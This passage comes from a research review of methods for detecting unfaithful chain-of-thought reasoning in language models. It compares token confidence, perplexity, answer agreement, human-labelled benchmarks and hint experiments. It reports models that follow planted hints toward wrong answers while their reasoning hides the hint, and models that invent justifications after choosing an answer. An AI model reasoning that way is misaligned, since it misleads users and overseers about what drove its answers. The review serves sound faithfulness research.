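The position and size of the scored stretch also matter in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which found that the score from the lowest 10% of groups depends strongly on how the text is divided. At every group length tested, a learned detector that used the confidence sequence separated right from wrong answers better than this score did.

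### When a score tracks length instead

A score can predict correctness without responding to logic if it tracks something else that predicts correctness. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested whether this is true of the least-confident-window score. She used a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and drew 16 samples for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. She measured how often the score ranked a correct sample above an incorrect one for the same problem.

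| AUROC within a problem | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shorter ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Least confident window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone did at least as well as the confidence score, and once she removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance. Hassid and colleagues had already found that shorter samples from reasoning models are more often right. Longer texts also tend to have lower minimums simply because they contain more windows, just as the coldest day of a year is usually colder than the coldest day of a month.

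Most of this effect comes from slow drift in confidence, which averaging over 2,048 tokens does not remove. If confidence fluctuated independently from token to token, averaging would smooth the fluctuations out and the effect would be small. When Mallappa extended the scored part of long MATH-500 samples from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average fell by 0.74. It fell by only 0.15 when she first shuffled the token confidences, which keeps the same values but removes the drift.

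Many of her samples, including 75% of those on GSM8K, were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so the window covered the whole text. Fu and colleagues used larger models and harder problems, where length may matter less. Her results don't show that their gains come from length, but their comparisons don't rule it out, because none uses length alone as a baseline.

Mallappa also found that token confidence drops sharply at words such as "Wait", where a model starts to reconsider its work, and recovers over about 50 tokens. The drop has the same shape in right and wrong samples. Wrong samples contain slightly more of these words, but any single drop may mark the point where the model corrects an error, so low confidence is not necessarily a sign of bad logic.

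### Confident text and good reasoning

In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of the reasoning text itself. They measured confidence in a sample as the average probability of its least probable 10% of tokens, on the grounds that many high-probability tokens are generic. They drew 16 samples per problem from nine open models on six benchmarks, ranked the samples by confidence, and had an LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) rate texts from the top half.

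The judge rated coherence, factual grounding, the usefulness of each step and "faithfulness". Faithfulness here means internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. The judge has to infer this from the text, so a high rating doesn't establish that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. The judge also saw the correct answer, which could influence its ratings. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those of human annotators.

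Greater confidence went with better reasoning in some models and worse reasoning in others. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, average quality rose from 85.7 out of 100 among the most confident half of the samples to 88.5 among the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7. Using the average log-probability of the whole text, instead of concentrating on the improbable tokens, produced almost the same ranking of the nine models (rank correlation 0.983).

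Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident tenth of samples was still right slightly more often than the DeepSeek model's, at 79.3% against 77.1%. Pathak and colleagues found that many of Phi-4-Reasoning's confident samples contained a short solution with the right answer, followed by repeated text. The repetition raised the confidence score but made the reasoning worse.

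## Both indicators against human labels of unfaithful reasoning

Most of the experiments so far tested the indicators against right and wrong answers. Testing them as signs of unfaithful reasoning requires texts labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and the main collection of these is FaithCoT-Bench, by Shen and colleagues. Perplexity did poorly when researchers tested it against these labels. Nobody appears to have tested answer agreement against them, but we can still use the labels to work out how well agreement would do if it detected only errors.

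### How the annotators labelled the texts

FaithCoT-Bench contains over 1,000 chains of thought from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions come from LogiQA, AQuA (algebra word problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HLE-Bio (the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge). Two specialists in language model reasoning labelled every chain independently. They then discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, checked each other's labels, and discarded the chains they could not settle.

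The annotators had to judge faithfulness from visible signs. Some signs, such as arguing for the chosen option while ignoring the others, suggest post-hoc reasoning. The rest suggest what Shen and colleagues call a spurious reasoning chain, whose steps look coherent but do not connect the question to the answer, often because a necessary step is missing. Spurious chains made up 58% of the unfaithful texts and post-hoc reasoning 42%.

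Signs like these are indirect evidence of unfaithful reasoning. A skipped step may accurately reflect a model that jumped to a conclusion, and a skilful rationalisation may show no sign. In one published example, the question is what the word "coma" originally stood for. The model writes that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concludes that it did not stand for any phrase, and picks the right option. The annotators marked this text as unfaithful because its conclusion overturned the earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion seems to follow from the earlier steps, since a word with a Greek root is not an acronym.

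Shen and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four sets of questions. They measured agreement after the annotators' discussions, so two people working separately would probably agree less.

### Perplexity as a yes-or-no detector

Shen and colleagues compared 11 detection methods, including a perplexity baseline taken from Cui and colleagues (2025), who used perplexity to shorten chains of thought. Cui and colleagues treated a step as dispensable if removing it hardly raised the perplexity of the reasoning. This measures how much the rest of the text depends on the step, which is somewhat related to faithfulness. Shen and colleagues say only that their version uses sentence fluency as a proxy, so it seems to omit the comparison between texts with and without a step. They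 do not give the threshold at which a text counts as unfaithful.

Perplexity scores are reported only for Llama and Qwen, the two models with public weights. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for detecting unfaithful texts.

| Questions | Llama, perplexity | Llama, random guessing | Qwen, perplexity | Qwen, random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 19.2 | 35.4 | 40.8 | 37.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.5 | 42.7 | 5.7 | 34.8 |
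| AQuA | 36.1 | 37.4 | 45.2 | 40.7 |
| HLE-Bio | 52.4 | 43.8 | 55.8 | 46.8 |

Perplexity beat random guessing in four of the eight cases and lost in the other four. The scores range from 5.7 to 55.8, which might suggest that perplexity works well for some questions and terribly for others. But F1 also depends on how many texts a detector flags, and the published results make it possible to work that out. Shen and colleagues give accuracy and κ alongside F1, and only one set of counts fits all three numbers and the scores of the other detectors on the same questions:

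| | Llama, LogiQA | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, HLE-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 88 | 97 | 38 |
| Unfaithful texts | 34 | 34 | 16 |
| Texts flagged | 18 | 1 | 27 |
| Flagged texts that were unfaithful | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Number expected by chance | 7.0 | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| F1 of perplexity | 19.2 | 5.7 | 55.8 |
| F1 of flagging every text | 55.7 | 51.9 | 59.3 |

The lowest F1 score comes from a baseline that correctly flagged one text out of 97 and flagged no others. The highest comes from a baseline that flagged 27 of 38 texts and was right about as often as chance would predict. Flagging every text would have produced a higher F1 in all three cases. The differences in F1 therefore mostly reflect the threshold and are not evidence that perplexity detects unfaithfulness in biology or misses it in logic.

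κ is a fairer summary here because it allows for the number of texts flagged. For perplexity, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.06 over the eight cases and was negative in six of them, so the baseline agreed with the annotators about as often as an unrelated label would. The row for random guessing is itself a little odd. Its accuracy was between 36% and 47% in all eight cases, whereas a fair coin would average 50%.

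An LLM judge that rated each text as a whole did much better, with F1 scores of 77.7, 76.1 and 69.2 in the three cases above. Its prompt describes post-hoc rationalisation and spurious reasoning in much the same terms as the annotators' instructions, so some of its success may come from applying the same criteria. Agreement of that kind doesn't establish that the criteria identify unfaithful reasoning.

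*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* repeats the perplexity scores for Llama and concludes that fluency is not enough to identify unfaithful reasoning. Its own detector traces how information flows through the model at selected tokens and compares the result with the written steps. It selects tokens using both the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and how much the reasoning changes when a different token is substituted. The average F1 was 71 with both measures, 62 with substitution alone and 58 with entropy alone. Token-level uncertainty thus helped locate the parts of a text worth examining, although a text's overall perplexity did not show whether it was faithful.

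### Perplexity as a ranking

AUROC needs no threshold, so it avoids the main problem with the F1 scores. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report it in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, where they tested perplexity as a baseline for a new detector, VERITAS. They used the texts in FaithCoT-Bench and some from a second benchmark, BonaFide.

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built BonaFide to provide labels that don't depend on an annotator's impression of the argument. In the part that Wang and colleagues used, each prompt contains a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the benchmark includes only texts whose answer follows the hint. A text is faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it leaves the hint out or attributes the answer to an invented source. This part has 1,016 texts from ten models, and 87.5% of the texts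 are unfaithful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested metrics based on altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, and some of these metrics ranked texts worse than chance.

The label is more objective than an annotator's, but it covers only one kind of unfaithfulness. Every answer in this part of BonaFide is wrong, so a score cannot do well there merely by detecting errors.

Wang and colleagues ran every text through two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and computed perplexity from their token probabilities. For Qwen3 and the texts in FaithCoT-Bench, this is always second-model perplexity, because Qwen3 wrote none of them. Llama wrote about a quarter. These are the AUROCs:

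| Texts | Scored by Qwen3-4B | Scored by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| AQuA | 0.558 | 0.455 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.540 | 0.616 |
| HLE-Bio | 0.520 | 0.443 |
| BonaFide | 0.582 | 0.450 |

The Qwen3 scores are all slightly above 0.5, but the average for Llama is 0.505. The two models ranked the same texts in opposite directions on three of the five sets. If perplexity measured a property of the reasoning, the choice of scoring model should matter much less. The small differences more likely reflect how closely a text's style matches each model's own.

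Information gain, another score based on token probabilities, did far better on BonaFide. It compares the probabilities of the reasoning text with and without the question in the context. Its AUROC on BonaFide was 0.847 with Qwen3 and 0.817 with Llama, but on FaithCoT-Bench it ranged from 0.425 to 0.692. One possible reason is that text mentioning the hint is much easier to predict when the hint is in the context. The score would then detect the mention, which is what the BonaFide label records, and would have no such advantage on other texts.

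VERITAS reached AUROCs of 0.883 and 0.842 on BonaFide and between 0.627 and 0.840 on FaithCoT-Bench. It runs Qwen3 or Llama on the text, translates the internal activations at each layer into words, and trains a classifier on how they develop over the text. This requires labelled examples and access to a model's weights. VERITAS may well detect features that correlate with unfaithful reasoning, but a different model usually wrote the text, and in those cases VERITAS has no access to the computation that produced it.

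### Detecting errors instead of unfaithfulness

A detector can do well on FaithCoT-Bench without responding to faithfulness, because unfaithful reasoning is more common when the answer is wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) measures this effect by testing how well one can detect unfaithful texts by knowing only which answers are wrong. This requires the answer key, so it is a point of comparison rather than a usable detector.

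On 633 texts from Llama and Qwen, this knowledge alone gave an AUROC of 0.696. None of the algorithmic metrics did better. Three of them were:

- Step removal deletes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes.
- Prefix instability reveals the text one step at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers move.
- Step support uses another model to count the steps that do not follow from the question and the earlier steps.

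Angdembay and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge how unfaithful each text was, without showing it the right answer. The judge's scores below cover all 1,303 labelled texts from the four models, and the other scores cover the 633.

| Signal | All texts | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
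| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Step support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| LLM judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The three metrics separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning moderately well in texts with right answers, but none was detectably better than chance in texts with wrong answers. The error ranges are wide enough that a small effect could still exist. The judge performed somewhat better than chance on wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.679, but this comes partly from differences between the four models. For each model separately, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.66.

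Step support's result on correct answers is mainly due to length. Longer texts contain more unsupported steps, and counting all the steps gives nearly the same AUROC (0.620). The share of unsupported steps was no better than chance.

A more serious problem, marked "reversed" in the table, is that unfaithful texts scored higher than faithful ones on step removal. The usual assumption is that an answer that changes when steps are removed depends on those steps, so a high score should indicate faithful reasoning. Used that way, step removal had an AUROC of 0.349. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can also fill in a missing step, so its answer hardly changes. A text built around one answer may stop supporting that answer when it loses a step.

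If they are right, tests that delete reasoning are a poor substitute for human labels. A researcher who validated an indicator against such a test could conclude that it detects unfaithfulness even though it ranks texts in the opposite order from the annotators. But the human labels also have weaknesses, and the disagreement alone does not show whether the tests or the labels are wrong.

### How strong the confound is

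The size of the effect depends on which version of the benchmark one uses. The counts in the paper by Shen and colleagues differ from those that Angdembay and colleagues found in the released data:

| | Benchmark paper | Released data |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Right answer, unfaithful | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong answer, faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 204 | 233 |
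| Share of unfaithful texts with wrong answers | 52% | 69% |
| Share of faithful texts with wrong answers | 24% | 29% |
| AUROC of a perfect error detector | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The last row follows from the two above it. A perfect error detector gives every text one of two scores, so the formula is the same as for agreement between two samples. In the released data, 233 of 340 unfaithful texts and 281 of 963 faithful ones have wrong answers:

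$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{233}{340}-\tfrac{281}{963}\right)\approx 0.70$$

Such a detector gives no information about faithfulness. It cannot distinguish reasoning that produced the answer from reasoning invented to justify it, whether the answer is right or wrong.

The two versions also raise doubts about the labels. The number of unfaithful texts with right answers fell from 185 to 107, even though the total number of texts rose from 1,183 to 1,303. Many labels must have changed or disappeared between versions, despite the high agreement between annotators. The benchmark's documentation also had the codes for right and wrong answers swapped until its maintainers corrected it in July 2026, so anyone who relied on the earlier documentation would have treated right answers as wrong.

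Part of the link between errors and unfaithfulness could come from the annotation. Annotators were told not to judge correctness, but Angdembay and colleagues think they could plausibly see whether the answer was right. Someone who knows an answer is wrong may read its reasoning more critically and find more skipped steps. Angdembay and colleagues defend their results by pointing out that the pattern stays the same with a separate yes-or-no label for faithfulness. But that label comes from the same benchmark and matches the first one for 95.7% of the texts, so it would probably share the same bias. Their better evidence is that step removal also ranked the texts in the wrong order among right answers that a model reached only after a hint.

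### What this means for answer agreement

Answer agreement predicts errors, so on this benchmark it would appear to predict unfaithfulness too. How well it would do can be calculated. Let A be the AUROC with which a score separates wrong answers from right ones, and suppose that the score has no relation to faithfulness among right answers or among wrong ones. Let u be the share of unfaithful texts with wrong answers, and f the share of faithful texts with wrong answers. If an unfaithful and a faithful text are both right or both wrong, the score ranks them at random. If only the unfaithful one is wrong, it ranks them correctly with probability A, and if only the faithful one is wrong, with probability 1 − A. Adding up the cases gives

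$$\text{AUROC for unfaithfulness}=\tfrac{1}{2}+(u-f)\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Del and colleagues found values of A between 0.71 and 0.79 for agreement among eight samples. With the released counts, u − f is 0.39, and agreement would reach an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.61 for unfaithfulness. With the counts from the paper, it would reach 0.56 to 0.58. These baselines are rough because they combine different models and questions. An AUROC of 0.60 for agreement on FaithCoT-Bench would show nothing beyond the ability to predict errors.

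The same calculation applies to perplexity. Cheng and colleagues found that it detected wrong answers to factual questions with an average AUROC of 0.66, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.56 for detecting unfaithfulness. The Qwen3 scores on FaithCoT-Bench, between 0.52 and 0.57, are no better.

Where agreement is a weaker guide to correctness, it is an even weaker guide to faithfulness. Ding found rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement and correctness. In the released data, the correlation between correctness and faithfulness is 0.35. If correctness is the only link between agreement and faithfulness, their correlation is the product of the two, or 0.07 to 0.21.

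Agreement might have its own link to faithfulness, but there seems to be no published test of this. The 11 methods in FaithCoT-Bench do not include answer agreement, and neither Angdembay and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues scored it. A fair test would need few resources. Researchers could draw ten more samples per question from Llama and Qwen, calculate agreement for each question, and compute the AUROC separately for right and wrong answers, so that detecting errors gives no advantage.

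Mehta came closest to a direct test. For 100 GSM8K problems and four models, he recorded how strongly the samples agreed and whether each sample was faithful. He reports how faithfulness changed with the number of samples, but not whether it was lower on questions where the samples disagreed.

His definition of faithfulness, that the answer must differ from the one given without reasoning, would also have distorted the comparison. Suppose ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 over three answers. The answer without reasoning can match at most seven of them, so at least three count as faithful. If all ten samples agree, either all of them count as faithful or none do. The faithful share is always at least 1 minus agreement, so disagreement between samples pushes measured faithfulness up whether or not the reasoning is actually faithful, while the hypothesis behind the indicator predicts that faithfulness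 falls as disagreement rises.

Of the measures scored against human labels, prefix instability is the most similar to self-consistency variance. It measures how much the answer changes within one text, while self-consistency variance compares answers between texts. Prefix instability had an AUROC of 0.659 on correct answers, meaning that annotators more often marked a text as unfaithful when the model's preferred answer kept shifting as the text went on. This gives the hypothesis a little support, but it may not extend to disagreement between samples, because a model's preferred answer can shift several times within every sample and still end up the same in all of them.

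A single agreement threshold may also not work for all questions. Shen and colleagues report that unfaithful reasoning was more common on both very easy and very hard questions. They attribute this to post-hoc rationalisation on the easy ones, and to skipped steps and contradictions on the hard ones. Samples usually agree on easy questions and disagree on hard ones, so low agreement might catch some of the unfaithful reasoning on hard questions but would miss it on easy ones.

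### Uncertainty about the answer and about the text

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* measures unfaithfulness from the tested model's token probabilities instead of human labels. A language model first identifies which earlier steps are needed to justify each step and the final answer. The researchers then compare the probabilities that the tested model gives to a step when given only the question, the question and the supporting steps, or everything written so far. The change from the first condition to the second measures how much the step depends on its supporting steps, and the change from the second to the third measures how much it depends on other steps. Unfaithfulness is the second change as a share of the total change.

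In the television example from the first section, the answer of 7.2% depends on the step that multiplies 0.24 by 0.3. If that step accounts for 1.94 nats of the answer's dependence on the text and the remaining steps account for 0.06, the answer's unfaithfulness is 0.06 / 2, or 0.03, which is close to the average for Qwen3-30B on the MATH problems.

The measure gave sensible results in a test with hidden information. The researchers told the model that an expert considered its original answer correct and instructed it not to mention this. On MATH, the unfaithfulness of the answer rose from 0.031 to 0.050, while that of the whole text hardly changed. When the hidden information was instead an outline of the solution, the unfaithfulness of the whole text rose from 0.177 to 0.189 on MATH and from 0.260 to 0.328 on questions that combine facts from several documents.

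They then compared unfaithfulness with the model's uncertainty about its answer. These are the rank correlations for Qwen3-30B:

| Questions | Unfaithfulness of the answer | Unfaithfulness of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.644 | 0.044 |
| Omni-MATH-2 (olympiad problems) | 0.796 | 0.145 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (facts from several documents) | 0.595 | 0.086 |

The other four models also showed a positive correlation for the answer, of at least 0.330. "Uncertainty" here means the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities while it writes the answer at the end of one text, so these correlations do not supply the missing evidence for self-consistency variance. Cheng and colleagues' work on factual questions suggests that a model can be almost certain of its answer at the end of every text and still reach different answers in different samples. The entropy of the answer tokens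 would then be low and self-consistency variance high.

Some of the correlation may also follow from how the measure works. If the supporting steps already make the answer almost certain, the other steps can change its probability only slightly unless they contradict it, so uncertainty and unfaithfulness will both be low. If the supporting steps leave several answers open, the other steps can influence the result more, and both can be high. This makes a strong correlation less surprising, and the correlation does not show that uncertain answers come from hidden influences outside the text.

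The weak and sometimes negative correlation for steps far from the answer is the relevant result for perplexity, which averages over all of a text's tokens. Most of those tokens belong to the reasoning steps, so even a strong association at the end would have little effect on perplexity.

The measure and the human labels also differ in how unfaithfulness relates to wrong answers. The measured unfaithfulness of Qwen3-30B's answers separated wrong answers from right ones with AUROCs of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.63 on the three sets of questions, and the other models showed no consistent pattern either. On FaithCoT-Bench, unfaithful reasoning is about twice as common with wrong answers as with right ones by the paper's counts, and more than three times as common by the released counts. The models and questions differ, so both results can be true. But one would also expect this difference if annotators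 tended to find fault with reasoning that led to a wrong answer, or if skipped steps and contradictions are signs of poor reasoning more than of unfaithful reasoning.

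## Hints and biases that make answers more consistent and reasoning less faithful

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by putting a hint in the prompt that favours one answer. They check whether the model switches to that answer and whether its reasoning mentions using the hint. Because they add the influence themselves, they don't have to infer it from the text, as human annotators do. These experiments matter for self-consistency variance because a hint can make samples agree more while making their reasoning less faithful.

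### The hint experiment

*Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Turpin, 2023) describes an early experiment with such biases. The prompt contained several solved questions, with their options reordered so that the right answer was always (A), followed by a new question for the model to answer. When biases like this one pointed to wrong answers, accuracy averaged over 13 tasks fell by as much as 36%, and the reasoning supported the favoured answer with no mention of the pattern. In many cases the reasoning was normal until near the end, where a mistake or a caveat led to the favoured answer.

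Turpin points out that an ordinary change of answer could come from random variation between samples. A planted hint, however, pushes the answer in a known direction. Passing this test is necessary for faithful reasoning but not sufficient, because a model that resists one hint, or admits to it, may still hide other influences.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version on 12 open reasoning models, with 300 questions from MMLU and the 198 in GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, at temperature 0. All six hints for a question pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. These are the results for the five hints that add text to the prompt:

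| What the hint claims | Answers switched | Reasoning admits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

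The hints changed the answer in about a third of runs, and the reasoning contained an acknowledgment of this in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

Acknowledgements were much less common in the final answers than in the reasoning, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of them. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

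### The rate depends on the judge

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) judged the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways and got different faithfulness rates. A keyword search alone gave 74.4%, adding a panel of three language models for texts without a keyword match gave 82.6%, and using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge gave 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is doubtful because the paper's separate rates for the five hints imply about 82% for the keyword search.

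The disagreement was greatest for the professor hint, where the keyword search and panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of texts and Claude found one in 53.9%. In 883 texts, only the search and panel found an acknowledgement, and in 2 texts, only Claude did. Many texts mention the professor and then present the answer as independently reasoned. Such a text counts as faithful under a rule that requires only a mention, but not under one that requires the text to present the hint as a reason for the answer.

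The choice of judging rule also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the search and panel, but seventh under Claude's judgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the search and panel and 74.8% under Claude's judgement, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39%. That study used less explicit hints and possibly a different version of the model, so judging rules don't explain the whole gap.

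### What a hint does to the spread of answers

A constructed example shows how a hint can make self-consistency variance misleading. Without a hint, six of ten samples give the right answer, A, and four give B. The spread is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48, which correctly indicates that the model is unsure. When the prompt adds that a professor favours B, all ten samples answer B, with reasoning that never mentions the professor. The spread falls to zero, its best possible value, although the answers are less accurate and the reasoning is less faithful. If the professor had favoured A, all ten answers would be right and the reasoning could still be unfaithful.

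Not every hint reduces the spread. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, and a hint raises the share of one of them from p to q. The spread then falls by

$$2p(1-p)-2q(1-q)=2(q-p)(p+q-1)$$

This is positive only if p + q is more than 1. In the example, p is 0.4 and q is 1, so the spread falls by 0.48. If the hint had raised B's share from 0.1 to 0.6, the spread would have risen from 0.18 to 0.48, and the indicator would have given a warning. The indicator misses hints that are strong or that favour an answer the model already tends to give.

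No published study seems to compare the spread of answers before and after a hint. Young generated only one answer per condition. The closest data come from *Thought Branches* (2025), in which Macar, Bogdan and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer MMLU questions 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without it. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of responses giving the hinted wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. A rise of that size could increase or reduce the spread, depending on how common that answer was without the hint.

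Macar and colleagues used these questions to study how the hint affects the answer. For each question, they took a reasoning text that followed the hint without mentioning it, cut it off after each sentence in turn, and had the model continue from each point without the hint in the prompt. The more of the text they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, so the bias seems to come from many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider.

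The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Mallappa found that token confidence drops at this word, so a hinted text may have fewer improbable passages and a lower perplexity. Perplexity would then err in the same direction as answer agreement, but nobody seems to have tested this inference.

A model is more likely to accept a wrong hint on a question if its answers to that question varied before the hint. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of each model's answers to ten-option questions, using 50 samples for GPT-5.4 and 100 for six open models. They then gave the model a four-option version, let it choose, and suggested a wrong option that was not among the four. GPT-5.4 switched on 5.5% to 16.6% of questions, depending on the subject, when all its earlier samples had agreed, and on 16.3% to 29.9% when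 they had not. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, where the rate rose from 7.0% to 77.2%.

A model whose samples all agree is therefore less likely to change its answer in response to a later suggestion, though it still can. But if the prompt already contains the hint, sampling doesn't show how much the answers would have varied without it. Guo and colleagues also did not check whether the reasoning mentioned the suggestion, so their results concern changes of answer, not faithfulness.

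Some evidence indicates that uncertainty estimates can remain useful when users make suggestions. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports that Brier scores tended to improve with suggestions, meaning the estimates predicted correctness better. The researchers retrained the estimation method on data that included suggestions, so it could learn how far to trust them, whereas plain answer agreement involves no such training.

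Sampling at a higher temperature does not reliably remove a model's bias toward one answer. In *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o always gave 7 when asked for a random digit at temperature 0. Higher temperatures spread the answers out but did not remove the preference. Rewording the prompt may reveal more. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) examines prompts with many valid answers, and counts a model as biased if at least 20 of 30 samples give the same answer. It then multiplies that answer's share of the samples by how often the answer persists when the prompt is reworded, and calls the bias deep if the product is above 0.40. An answer with a share of 0.90 that persists 30% of the time scores 0.27, so its apparent stability depends mostly on the wording.

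### Asking the same question both ways round

The form of a question can also create a bias, without any planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* with 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They removed ties and ambiguous comparisons, so exactly one question in each pair should have the answer "Yes". They drew ten samples per question at temperature 0.7.

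A constructed example shows what the second question adds. Suppose X is smaller than Y, and a model gives the same answer in all ten samples of each question:

| What determines the answer | Is X bigger? | Is Y bigger? | Spread of each | Do the answers conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right sizes | No | Yes | 0 | No |
| The wrong sizes, recalled every time | Yes | No | 0 | No |
| A preference for "No" | No | No | 0 | Yes |

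Sampling either question more times would not distinguish these cases. Asking both questions reveals the preference for "No" but not the false belief, because the false belief leads to wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

Arcuschin and colleagues count a pair as unfaithful if it meets three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points. With ten samples each, this means that at least 15 of the 20 answers are the same.
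- Over all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is longer, the share of "Yes" answers differs from 50% by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question with lower accuracy is the one where this bias favours the wrong answer.

The rates below are percentages of all pairs. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
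| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

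Accuracy alone does not explain the rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking had four times as many unfaithful pairs as Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, although the two were about equally accurate. Changing the temperature made little difference, and GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at temperatures from 0.3 to 1. The researchers also drew 100 samples per question for the flagged pairs of eight models with low rates. On average, 76% of the pairs still met the conditions, so some of the others had probably been flagged by chance.

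The conditions don't require the model to answer both questions consistently. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "No" in 198 of 200 samples. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered "No" in 126 of 200 samples. The spread was 0.02 for the first question and 0.47 for the second, so ordinary sampling would have given a warning for the question the model usually got wrong.

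A more direct measure of conflict is the chance that a random answer to one question contradicts a random answer to the other. Here it is 0.99 × 0.63 + 0.01 × 0.37, or about 0.63. For a model that always answers "No" to both, it would be 1, even though the spread of answers to each question would be zero.

A contradiction shows that no single stable rule produced both answers, but it does not prove that the model chose an answer first and justified it afterwards. The wording might instead affect which facts the model recalls. In about half of the flagged pairs, the only visible pattern was that the model changed the facts it stated, which fits either explanation. In 18% of the flagged pairs (the median across models), the model switched arguments without changing the facts, so recall cannot explain those pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the models' activations partly encoded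 the bias before the reasoning began.

More reasoning sometimes made answers clearer but less faithful. With a short thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to give a clear answer in at least one of ten samples on 27% of questions. With a long budget this fell to 6.5%, but the model invented reasons for some of its answers, and unfaithful pairs became more common. A model that gives the same answer in every sample can therefore be less honest than one that admits it doesn't know.

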